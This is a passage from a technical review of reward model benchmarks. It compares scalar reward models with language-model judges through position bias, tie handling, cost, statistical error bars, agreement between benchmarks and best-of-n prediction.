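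Wang objects that such flags can penalize developers for releasing their data. Lambert could find the Skywork overlap only because the dataset was public, and a developer who hides the data avoids the risk of a flag. Wang proposes labelling every entry by whether its developer has released the training data and method, only the model, or neither. The label wouldn't correct any scores, but readers could see which ones outsiders can investigate.

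### New prompts and private tests

New prompts prevent overlap with older training data. In Malik and colleagues' comparison of nine reward model benchmarks, only RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes used previously unreleased prompts. That protection weakens once the benchmark is published. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that fixed test items may enter later training data, even if the benchmark's builders transformed older items to make them look new.

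Other teams use material that is already public. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) builds a reward model benchmark from the validation portions of existing datasets, which developers usually leave out of training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) limits its tests to benchmarks released no more than a month before the base model. That leaves little time for the items to enter the base model's training data, but they could still appear in preference data collected later.

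A private test set gives stronger protection because developers can't train on items they never receive. Wang recommended this in July 2025, when the main reward model benchmarks all had public data. Three months later, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) introduced *ProfBench*, planning to publish half of its data and keep the other half private. ProfBench tests whether language model judges can tell if a professional report meets specific criteria, such as mentioning a particular financial risk. Experts wrote the criteria and supplied the labels for 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting.

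Splitting the data also makes overfitting measurable. If the halves are equally difficult, a model that scores much higher on the public half has probably adapted to it. But outsiders can't inspect the private half for wrong labels or giveaways like the boxed answers in RewardBench's mathematics items. Testing a commercial model also means sending the private questions to its provider, who may store them. And developers can tune against the private score if the organizers report it after every submission, so the organizers need to limit the number of attempts.

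## Can scalar reward models and language-model judges be ranked on one list?

RewardBench 2 ranks scalar reward models and generative judges together. Six of the 21 entries in Malik and colleagues' main table are judges. The scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B comes first with 84.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model used as a judge, comes fifth with 79.5. But the two models evaluate responses in different ways, and their running costs differ greatly. A judge's score also depends on how the testers prompt it.

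### How each kind of entrant reaches a verdict

A scalar reward model scores each response without seeing the others, so their order can't affect its scores.

Judges differ in whether they read responses together or separately, and in whether they pick a winner or give scores. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges of the two main types on the same 22,000 preference pairs. Their pairwise judges read two responses together, reason about them in writing and name the better one. Their pointwise judges read one response at a time and score it from 0 to 10. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches in DeepSeek-GRM, which reads all the responses together, writes principles for judging them, and then scores each one from 1 to 10.

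A model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO) can enter a benchmark without writing a verdict or having a scoring layer. DPO trains a policy to favour chosen over rejected responses, compared with a frozen reference model. The change in a response's probability then serves as an implicit reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

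Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities that the trained policy and the reference model assign to response $y$ given prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, and the response with the larger log-ratio has the higher reward.

Suppose training raises the log-probability of response A from −46 to −40 and that of response B from −33 to −30. A's log-ratio is 6 and B's is 3, so A scores higher, even though the model is more likely to write B both before and after training. Scoring a response requires running it through both the trained model and the reference model (the model before training), so the method works only if the reference model is available.

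In the 2024 table by Lambert and colleagues, the DPO model tulu-2-dpo-70b scored 76.1 and Llama 3 70B Instruct, the best open judge, scored 75.4. ArmoRM, a scalar reward model, scored far higher, at 89.0. Some later tables group different types of model together. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists DPO models under generative reward models in its RM-Bench results, with averages between 57.5 and 63.8. DPO models use an implicit reward and don't write a verdict, so their low averages aren't evidence about judges.

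### Ranking the responses or rating each one

Malik and colleagues test every judge in two ways. In the ranking test, the judge sees all four responses and picks the best. In the rating test, it scores each response separately on a scale from 1 to 10, and the response with the highest score counts as its pick.

Judges often give several responses the same rating. If the chosen response shares the top rating with one other response, the judge gets half a point. A three-way tie gets 0.33 and a four-way tie 0.25. Breaking ties at random, as Liu and colleagues do for DeepSeek-GRM, gives the same expected score. Whitehouse and colleagues count a tie as a failure in their strictest measure.

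Suppose a language-model judge gives the chosen response the sole highest rating on 60% of items and ties it with one other response for the highest rating on another 20%. The judge scores 70% if these ties get half credit and 60% if they get none. Scalar reward models rarely produce ties because their scores aren't limited to ten whole numbers.

Malik and colleagues report the better of the two results for each judge, because nobody has settled how best to prompt one. A sensible user would also pick the better method, but reporting only the better result favours judges over scalar reward models, which have only one result each. Judges whose two results differ most benefit most. Choosing the better of two noisy results also inflates a score slightly, as does publishing the best of several versions of a model.

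The user may also be unable to apply the better method. Picking the best of four responses is enough for best-of-n sampling, but PPO needs a reward for every response. The table doesn't show which method produced each judge's score.

### Which response comes first

Pairwise judges often change their verdict when the two responses swap places, a tendency called position bias. On JudgeBench, Whitehouse and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was right on 67.4% of pairs in one order and 42.3% in the other, but on only 32.3% in both orders. Their J1-Llama-70B, whose training data included every pair in both orders, scored 68.9% and 72.6%, but was right in both orders on only 60.0%.

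J1-Llama-70B could appear on a JudgeBench list with about 71 if it judges each pair in a single order, or with 60 if it must be right in both orders. A scalar reward model scores the same under both rules. A judge that guesses at random gets 50% under the first rule and 25% under the second.

This difference affects published comparisons. In their paper on the hybrid Fast-Slow Thinking RM, Wu and colleagues list J1-Llama-70B at 60.0 on JudgeBench and the scalar model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B at 70.2. Averaging J1's two single-order scores gives 70.8, which removes the gap. Wu and colleagues seem to score their own model by the easier rule. Their error analysis covers 700 decisions on JudgeBench's 350 pairs, and the model's reasoning mode got 505 (72.1%) right, almost the same as the 72.4% in their main results.

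The scoring rule can determine whether a judge seems better at comparing responses or at rating them. The table below shows J1's results under two rules. The strict rule requires a pairwise judge to be right in both response orders and a pointwise judge to rate the chosen response higher. The lenient rule averages the two orders and gives half credit for tied ratings.

| Judge and benchmark | Pairwise, strict | Pointwise, strict | Pairwise, lenient | Pointwise, lenient |
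|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 8B, JudgeBench | 42.0 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 61.7 |
| J1 70B, JudgeBench | 60.0 | 60.0 | 70.8 | 68.3 |
| J1 8B, PPE correctness | 39.1 | 53.8 | 58.8 | 58.5 |
| J1 70B, PPE correctness | 61.2 | 65.0 | 72.6 | 71.9 |

On PPE's correctness set, the judges score higher pointwise under the strict rule and slightly lower under the lenient one. Only the smaller judge, on JudgeBench, scores higher pointwise under both rules.

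Training can reduce position bias but hasn't removed it. When Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded the smaller pairwise judge only when it was right in both orders, the share of verdicts that flipped on PPE's correctness set fell from 36.8% to 28.7%.

### Votes, reasoning and blocked requests

A judge that samples its text at random can give a different verdict each time, so testers can run it repeatedly and combine the results. For DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues add up the ratings:

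$$S_i^{*} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{ij}$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the rating of response $i$ in run $j$, and $k$ is the number of runs. With 32 runs, the total lies between 32 and 320, so ties are much less likely than with a single ten-point rating.

Sampling a language-model judge several times can raise its benchmark score, but a scalar reward model normally gives the same score every time, so repeating it adds nothing. DeepSeek-GRM's average over four benchmark scores rose from 67.9 with one sampled run to 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. When the team trained a scalar model to predict which runs had judged correctly and used only the half it scored highest, the average rose to 72.8. J1-Llama-70B gained less from 32 votes, rising from 69.6 to 70.4 on PPE.

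Extended reasoning doesn't always make a language-model judge more accurate. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models with and without it on pairs from RewardBench 2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 91.6% to 93.1% with reasoning, but the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 92.6%, lower than the chat version's 93.4%. A judge can also fail to reach a definite verdict, as one of Wu and colleagues' four-billion-parameter models often did on JudgeBench, where it scored 55.1%. A version that had first learned to give quick verdicts scored 69.4%.

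Judges that run on a company's servers are also at a disadvantage because safety filters may block some requests, while a scalar reward model on the tester's own computer has no such filter. Malik and colleagues note that filters may have blocked some of their safety items. If a filter blocked 6% of those items and each counted as a loss, the judge could lose up to six points on Safety and one point overall.

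### One judge with two scores

Lai and colleagues report 90.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on RewardBench 2, compared with 79.5 in the benchmark's own paper. The main difference between the two evaluations is that Lai and colleagues score pairs instead of sets of four.

The two figures could reflect the same ability. Each four-response item has three rejected responses, so a judge that wins 90.1% of pairs would win between 70.3% and 90.1% of these items, or 73.1% if its errors were independent. The published 79.5 is within the range, and so is Gemini's average without the Ties domain, 79.2.

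Putting both kinds of score in one column would produce misleading rankings. Gemini would move from fifth place to first, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model that scores 85.3 on pairs, would rank above Skywork, which scores 84.1.

Anyone with a scalar reward model's saved scores can recalculate its accuracy for pairs or for sets of four. A judge that only picked the best of four has to run again, because its verdict doesn't show how it would have compared the other three.

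### What a verdict costs

A scalar reward model runs the network once over each response, which is called a forward pass. The 8 minutes that Malik and colleagues report for an average eight-billion-parameter model covers more than 7,000 responses, or roughly 15 per second. A judge needs another pass for each token it writes, and J1's pairwise judges settled at about 500 tokens of reasoning per verdict.

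Wu and colleagues measured the difference in speed within one eight-billion-parameter model that can judge a pair with a single token or after reasoning. A one-token verdict took 0.12 seconds and a reasoned one took 27 seconds. At those speeds, one GPU judging a million pairs one at a time would take about 33 hours with one-token verdicts and 313 days with reasoned ones. Processing many pairs at once would shorten both times.

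Comparing responses in pairs multiplies the cost. Rating $n$ responses takes $n$ calls to the judge, but comparing every pair takes

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

calls, which is 28 for eight responses. *MatrixReward* (2026) reports what these calls bought when judges supplied the rewards for training:

| Judging method | Calls per group of responses | Total judge tokens | Average on four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
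| DAPO, pointwise | 8 | 0.07 billion | 56.1 |
| SAW, pointwise | 8 | 0.07 billion | 57.4 |
| RRC-SCR, pairwise | 28 | 0.58 billion | 61.8 |
| MatrixReward, one call per pair | 28 | 0.52 billion | 62.2 |
| MatrixReward, one call per criterion | 112 | 2.00 billion | 63.0 |

The pairwise methods did better than the pointwise ones, but the two differ in more than the number of calls. Gaining the last 0.8 points took nearly four times as many tokens.

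The strongest commercial judges cost too much for most training runs. *OSReward* (2026) tests how well judges evaluate AI agents that operate computers. A single pass over its full test set cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5. On the hardest part, these two scored 69.7% and 67.3%, while the best judge costing under $3 scored 57.0%. On the full set, cutting the price 42-fold lowered the score by only about three points. A ranking on easier items can therefore hide how much accuracy a cheap judge loses on hard ones.

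A model that takes less compute to run can also give a better training result. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an eight-billion-parameter generative judge with a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal state of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Judging took 2.33 hours with the probe and 24.98 hours with the generative judge. The policy trained with the probe scored 0.643 on a science test, while the one trained with the generative judge scored 0.594. However, GPT-4o labelled the probe's training data and also graded the policies, so the probe may have benefited from learning GPT-4o's preferences.

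A ranking that ignores cost can guide someone who needs a few hundred verdicts, but someone with millions of responses to score needs to know which model is most accurate within their budget. The top entry on RewardBench 2 is a scalar reward model with eight billion parameters, so both people would choose it. Further down the list, buyers can't tell from the order whether a model that scores two points higher costs twice as much or two hundred times as much.

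### Where each kind leads

The fairest comparisons use the same base model for both types. Liu and colleagues trained a scalar reward model, DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, from the same base model as DeepSeek-GRM-27B, using all the training data compatible with both.

| Benchmark | Scalar model | Judge, one verdict | Judge, 32 votes with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 | 90.4 |
| PPE, human votes | 68.3 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
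| PPE, correctness | 66.7 | 59.8 | 63.2 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| Average | 68.6 | 69.9 | 72.8 |

With one verdict per item, the judge leads by 1.3 points overall, but without RMB the scalar model would lead by two points. RMB's labels come from GPT-4's ratings, which might favor another language model that writes ratings. The scalar model did better on both halves of PPE, even against 32 votes per item from the judge.

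Other judges do well on PPE's correctness set, whose questions have checkable answers. J1-Llama-70B scored 72.9 there, compared with 66.7 for DeepSeek's scalar model, although J1 is much larger and its training data included 5,000 mathematics pairs. On human votes, the scalar model scored higher, with 68.3 to J1's 66.3.

Reasoning judges took a clear lead on RM-Bench in the spring of 2025. The best judge in *RM-R1*, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 83.9, while the best scalar reward model in the same table averaged 70.1. In mathematics, the judge scored 91.8 and the best scalar model 71.4. But the scalar models dated from 2024, and two months after *RM-R1*, Skywork's flagship scalar model reached 96.0 on RM-Bench. The gap therefore reflected how those particular models were trained more than a limit of scalar reward models.

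The benefits of reasoning are clearer when data is scarce. Wu and colleagues built their hybrid on Qwen3-8B, the same base as Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. They trained it on 20,000 preference pairs, while the Skywork model was trained on more than 20 million. The hybrid scored 87.9 on RM-Bench against Skywork's 82.6, but trailed by 1.7 points on RewardBench and 0.4 on JudgeBench.

On RewardBench 2, the best scalar reward models and the best language-model judges lead in different domains. In Malik and colleagues' table, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 89.8 in mathematics, while the best scalar model scores 77.6. The scalar models lead on safety, 96.9 to 91.3, and on precise instructions, 66.3 to 61.9. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved in both of these domains when given written guidance, which suggests that judges lose some of these points only because they aren't given the benchmark's standards.

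### One list or separate lists?

Hybrid models make the two kinds hard to separate. Wu and colleagues' model first gives a one-token verdict, A or B. It writes out its reasoning only if the probabilities of A and B are close and too much probability has gone to other tokens. Across three benchmarks, this cut token use by 22.5% with almost no loss of accuracy.

The model also makes mistakes on different items when it answers quickly than when it reasons first. On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected 180 of its 700 quick verdicts but introduced errors in 127 that had been right. A perfect rule for choosing between the two modes for each item would reach 90.3% accuracy, far above either mode alone.

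Xue and colleagues' model instead samples several quick answers and reasons at length only if fewer than 80% of them agree. About 58% of their benchmark samples did not need long reasoning. DeepSeek-GRM with filtered votes is also a hybrid, since a scalar model selects which of the judge's runs count toward the vote.

The case for a common list is that developers choose between scalar models and judges. Separate lists would hide that an eight-billion-parameter scalar model beats much larger judges on RewardBench 2, and would force hybrids into a category that doesn't fit. Judges give written reasons that a person can inspect, though Lai and colleagues found that a judge can reach the right verdict with a wrong rationale.

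Separate lists make more sense when the entrants perform different tasks. A judge that picks the best of four responses can compare them directly, which gives it an advantage over a model that scores each response alone. But such a judge doesn't supply the reward for each response that PPO needs. Results from 32 votes, or from the better of two prompting methods, measure a whole procedure rather than a single verdict.

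Scalar reward models and language-model judges can reasonably share one list if they are all tested on the same items in the same format, and if each row gives the judging method, how ties and response order were handled, the number of votes and the cost. Readers could then remove the rows they can't use. Someone training with PPO would compare scalar reward models only with judges that rated each response separately, and would ignore the scores those judges got by picking a winner.

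## Do small gaps in score mean anything, and do benchmarks agree on the order?

In Malik and colleagues' main table for RewardBench 2, 16 of the 20 gaps between neighbouring models are smaller than one point. The models in eighth and fifteenth place are only 1.4 points apart. Whether their order means anything depends on how much the scores would change if the benchmark used different items of the same kind.

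### The sampling error of a score

A scalar reward model gives the same scores every time, so its accuracy on a fixed benchmark never varies. But users care about prompts that aren't in the benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats a benchmark's items as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar ones. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ items right, the standard error of its accuracy is

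$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy on the whole supply. In about 95% of samples, the two differ by less than 1.96 standard errors.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the table, got 66.3% of the 160 precise instructions items right. The standard error is 3.7 points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be between 59% and 74%. Scores on the larger domains have much smaller standard errors.

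| Domain | Items | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | 1.7 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | 66.3 | 3.7 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 77.6 | 3.1 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | 0.8 |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4 | 0.6 |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | 3.9 |

(The figure for Ties is rough, because that score isn't a plain accuracy.) The standard error of the six-domain average is

$$\frac{1}{6}\sqrt{1.7^2 + 3.7^2 + 3.1^2 + 0.8^2 + 0.6^2 + 3.9^2} \approx 1.1.$$

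The three smallest domains hold less than a quarter of the items but contribute about 90% of the sum under the root.

A gap between two models is less certain than either score. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$, or about 1.5 points for the top two models. Their gap would have to reach 3 points to be unlikely to arise by chance, but the leader is only 2.0 points ahead of the generative judge LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, warns that a 2-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise.

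Other benchmarks differ widely in precision. The standard error is 2.4 points at 70% accuracy on JudgeBench's 350 pairs, but only 0.4 points at 65% accuracy on PPE's 16,038 human votes.

The formula assumes that the items are independent, but related items carry less information. Miller found that allowing for related questions nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, a test that repeats each mathematics question in several languages, and tripled it on a reading test with many questions per passage. RewardBench's 984 code items are also related, because they are 164 tasks repeated in six programming languages. At 95% accuracy, the standard error would be 0.7 points if these items were independent, and 1.7 points if a reward model always got a task right in all six languages or in none.

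### Testing two models on the same items

The calculation for the top two models was too pessimistic, because both models judged the same items. Some items are hard for nearly every model. A sample with many hard items would lower both scores and might hardly change the gap. Miller's formula for this paired comparison subtracts the shared part of the error:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

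Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results on individual items. The test can detect smaller gaps when $\rho$ is larger.

Suppose reward model A gets 106 of the 160 precise instructions items right and model B gets 98, a gap of 5 points. The scores alone don't show how often the models disagreed:

| Outcome | Models rarely disagree | Models often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 96 | 72 |
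| Only A right | 10 | 34 |
| Only B right | 2 | 26 |
| Both wrong | 52 | 28 |
| Standard error of the gap | 2.1 points | 4.8 points |

The unpaired formula gives 5.4 points in both cases. The paired formula shows that A's lead is hard to attribute to chance in the first case, where A won 10 of the 12 disagreements, but could easily be due to chance in the second, where it won 34 of 60.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) measured paired errors for more than 100,000 pairs of language models. On most tests, the standard error of the gap was about as large as that of a single model's score, which is what the formula gives when $\rho$ is 0.5. If reward models behave similarly, a gap on RewardBench 2 needs to be about 2.1 points to be distinguishable from noise. The leader's margin of 2.0 points is slightly too small, and so is every other gap between neighbours in the table.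 The 3.6-point gap between first and third place is clearly large enough.

Two models with neighbouring scores might still differ reliably if they make very similar mistakes, but checking this requires item-by-item results, which a table of averages leaves out. Miller recommends publishing the paired differences with their standard errors. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark built around individual users' preferences, does publish 95% confidence intervals for its rankings.

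Generative judges have another source of error because their verdicts can vary between runs. Averaging the accuracy over several runs reduces this error. In Miller's example, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs could cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of items. Averaging leaves the expected score unchanged, whereas taking a majority vote across runs usually changes it.

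### The same scores under another average

Because RewardBench 2 weights its six domains equally, each of the 102 Ties prompts counts almost five times as much as each of the 495 Focus items. Giving every item the same weight changes most of the ranks in the published table. Three examples show how far models can move:

| Model | Published average | Rank | Average over items | Rank among the same 21 models |
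|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 5 | 80.4 | 14 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 6 | 84.4 | 4 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 8 | 83.0 | 6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is strongest in mathematics, which has only 183 items. On Focus, the largest domain, it scores 80.5, the lowest score in the table. Gemini 2.5 Flash drops further, from seventh place to twentieth, while the top three models keep their places.

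Neither average is the correct one. The size of a domain depends on how many prompts passed the builders' filters and has little to do with how much anyone needs the skill. Weighting by item would lower the leader's standard error from 1.1 to 0.7 points, but it would give just over half of the weight to Focus and Safety, where the best models are already close to the maximum score. For a particular use, the scores on the relevant domains are a better guide than either average.

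The choice of average decides which of two models comes first on Tan and colleagues' JudgeBench, whose categories differ in size. A micro-average is the share of all pairs judged correctly, and a macro-average is the mean of the four category scores. Zhilin Wang pointed out in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that Liu and colleagues reported macro-averages in the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper, although JudgeBench officially uses the micro-average.

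| Category | Pairs | Skywork flagship | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | 79.9 | 67.5 |
| Reasoning | 98 | 78.6 | 89.8 |
| Mathematics | 56 | 89.3 | 87.5 |
| Programming | 42 | 85.7 | 100 |
| Macro-average | | 83.4 | 86.2 |
| Micro-average | | 81.7 | 80.9 |

The judge, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, leads by 2.8 points under one rule and trails by 0.8 under the other, the micro-average. The micro-average gap is only three items (283 correct against 286, out of 350), which is a tie for practical purposes. The category scores are more informative. The scalar model is clearly better on knowledge and the judge on reasoning and programming, although Zhilin Wang's probe, described earlier, casts doubt on the scalar model's knowledge score.

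### Two findings about agreement

If small gaps in score are unreliable, one remedy is to check whether several benchmarks rank the models in the same order. Two teams have done this and got very different results.

Malik and colleagues scored 17 reward models of their own on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and both halves of PPE. The Pearson correlations between pairs of these five evaluations range from 0.89, for RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes, to 0.98.

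Liu and colleagues compared benchmarks across public reward models and found much weaker agreement. Zhilin Wang singles out their figure for agreement between RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes, which is 0.03. Above a RewardBench score of about 80, further gains often don't carry over to other benchmarks. For example, QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 scores 8.4 points higher than the older FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 on RewardBench and 7.8 points higher on RewardBench 2, but 5.9 points lower on PPE's human votes and 9.1 points lower on RMB.

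The second result suggests that a model's rank on one benchmark is almost no help in predicting its rank on the other, although the first result alone would lead a reader to conclude that one benchmark is as good as another.

### Why the correlations differ

Malik and colleagues included some very poor models, which they had trained on data with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. The three weakest scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives about 25. The worst scored 21.9 on RewardBench and 36.2 on PPE's human votes, where guessing gives 50. Any reasonable benchmark puts such a model at the bottom, which raises the Pearson correlation, as model A did in the invented example near the start.

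A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a reward model's score on each of two benchmarks is the sum of a general ability, which both measure, and a separate part that affects only one. If general ability varies across models with variance $V$ and each separate part with variance $S$, the correlation between the benchmarks is

$$\frac{V}{V+S}.$$

If the separate parts have a standard deviation of 3 points, $S$ is 9. The same benchmarks then have a correlation of 100/109, or 0.92, among models whose general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 4/13, or 0.31, among models of similar ability, where the standard deviation is 2 points.

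The published scores allow a direct check. The table gives the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes for different groups of models.

| Reward models | Number | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All of Malik and colleagues' models | 17 | 0.89 |
| The same without the three weakest | 14 | 0.46 |
| Older public scalar models in Liu and colleagues' results | 24 | 0.04 |
| The same without QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 23 | 0.31 |
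| Skywork-Reward-V2 series | 8 | 0.93 |
| Older public models and the V2 series together | 32 | 0.48 |

Removing three of the 17 models cuts Malik and colleagues' correlation of 0.89 nearly in half. Removing the same three lowers the correlation between RewardBench and RewardBench 2 only from 0.97 to 0.90. These two benchmarks also agree fairly well across the 24 public models, with a correlation of 0.87. Agreement is weak mainly between tests of whether a response is correct, safe or on topic and records of which response people preferred.

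The range of quality is only part of the explanation, because the Skywork-Reward-V2 series has no terrible models and still gives 0.93. Its eight models learned from largely the same data and differ mostly in size and base model. A stronger base raises both scores, so the two benchmarks agree. The older public models come from developers who used different data and training methods, and some of those choices help on one benchmark and hurt on another. Contamination could have the same effect. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a variant of a Skywork model with a modified loss function, ties for the best RewardBench 2 score of the 24 models (76.7) but has the lowest score on human votes (52.3).

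A developer who compares versions of one recipe at different sizes can therefore expect benchmarks to agree on their order. But people usually consult a leaderboard to choose among leading models from different developers, and they can't expect the same agreement there.

None of these correlations is precise. With 24 models, a measured correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true value between about −0.37 and 0.44. With 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.46 is compatible with a true value between about −0.09 and 0.80. These ranges overlap, so the two teams' results don't clearly contradict each other once the weakest models are excluded. The ranges are also too narrow, because they assume the models are unrelated, when many of the public ones share a base model or training data.

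The same pattern appears in benchmarks for language models. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) compared more than 50 benchmarks using the Kendall correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks order the same way minus the share they order differently. It ranges from −1 to 1. Agreement was lower among models of adjacent rank than among randomly chosen ones, and the top three models almost never came in the same order. With few models, the correlation depended heavily on which ones were included. Between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, it ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99. Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models and reporting agreement separately for wide and narrow ranges of quality.

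### Large gaps can vanish too

A gap in score can be far too large to be due to chance and still not hold up on another test of the same skill. On the precise-instructions part of RewardBench 2, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 66.3 and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 scores 41.9, a gap of more than four standard errors even by the unpaired formula. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) also tests judgements of instruction-following, by comparing each model's ranking of several responses with the correct one. The two models' average Kendall correlations with the correct rankings were 0.133 and 0.124, both close enough to zero that neither model ranked the responses much better than chance. The standard error only accounts for variation among items built in the same way, and IF-RewardBench builds its items differently.

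*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper reversal. Items on which two models agree can't show which is better, so the team looked for strong disagreements. They generated five responses to each of 1,000 prompts and had ten reward models score them. For each of the 45 pairs of models, they kept the ten response pairs on which the two models' preferences differed most in strength. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which response in each pair was better.

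Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with Claude on 91.6% of its pairs, though it ranks twelfth in RewardBench 2's published table. The model that leads that table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, came last with 24.9%, just below the next-lowest model at 26.0%.

The result doesn't show that the RewardBench 2 ranking is wrong. The selected pairs are extreme by design, and a reward model can fail badly on a few of them while judging ordinary pairs better than its rivals. The team also put the models' scores on a common scale using each model's highest and lowest scores, so one outlier can shrink the gaps between that model's other scores and change which pairs are selected. And one language model supplied all the labels. But a developer who plans to optimize hard against a reward model has reason to care about its extreme mistakes, which an average over ordinary items can hide.

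## Do benchmark scores predict results in best-of-n sampling?

Best-of-n sampling resembles a benchmark more closely than any other use of a reward model does. The policy stays fixed, so the reward model scores only the kind of text that the policy ordinarily writes, and it only has to rank a good response first in a short list. A benchmark item with one chosen and three rejected responses tests almost the same skill as best-of-4 sampling. Benchmark scores should therefore be more likely to predict results in best-of-n sampling than in other uses.

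*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all responses correctly is optimal for best-of-n sampling, for any policy and any $n$. The highest-scoring response is always the best of the $n$ responses, so the sizes of the gaps between scores don't matter. In RLHF, such a model can do worse than a less accurate one. Real reward models make mistakes, so only experiments can show how well their accuracy predicts best-of-n results.

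### 113 reward models and one generator

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven evaluations: GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval+ (programming), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), PopQA (factual questions), IFEval (precise instructions) and AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests). Each reward model scored the responses, and the team graded the highest-scoring one as if it were the language model's only answer.

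Average scores on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with average results on the seven evaluations. The Factuality domain predicted the results best, and the mathematics domain predicted results on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+ especially well. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven evaluations directly tests those skills. Results on IFEval and PopQA were harder to predict, but they also correlated less with results on the other evaluations, so the benchmark isn't the only cause.

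A correlation of 0.87 still leaves room for error. If someone predicts the downstream result from the benchmark score with a straight line, the typical error is

$$\sqrt{1-0.87^2} = 0.49$$

times the standard deviation of the results. If the results vary across models with a standard deviation of 4 points, the prediction is typically off by about 2 points.

### Why a weak generator gives a clearer result

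Malik and colleagues also tried stronger generators: the finished Tulu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. More of these models' responses were correct, so using a reward model to choose among them made less difference. With these generators, results on the different evaluations no longer correlated with one another, so the team kept the weaker generator.

A prompt can distinguish two reward models only if some of its responses are better than others. Suppose a share $q$ of the prompts have both right and wrong responses. Real differences between reward models are then proportional to $q$, while chance errors are proportional to $\sqrt{q}$. If a stronger generator cuts $q$ to a tenth of its value, the real differences also shrink to a tenth, but the chance errors shrink only to about a third.

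Say the real differences have a standard deviation of 3 points with the weak generator and the chance errors 1 point. Even a benchmark that measured true ability perfectly would then have a correlation of only

$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{3^2+1^2}} = 0.95$$

with the measured results. With the stronger generator, the two standard deviations would be 0.3 and 0.32 points, and the highest possible correlation would be 0.69.

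A weak generator is therefore a sensible choice for testing whether a benchmark measures anything useful. But the 0.87 figure comes from favourable conditions, and a developer with a stronger policy should expect a lower figure on the same tasks. Part of the drop would be harmless, since the choice of reward model matters little when nearly every response is right. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a strong generator is given prompts it often gets wrong, which is when a developer would most want a reward model's help.

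### What happens without the worst models

The 113 models cover a wide range of scores, which raises the correlation, as it does for the correlations between benchmarks. Most of them are probably among the 120 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained for the paper, varying the data, the base model, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Those 120 include the deliberately poor models described earlier.

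A standard formula estimates how much. If a group of models has only a fraction $u$ of the full group's spread in benchmark scores, a correlation of $r$ becomes

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}},$$

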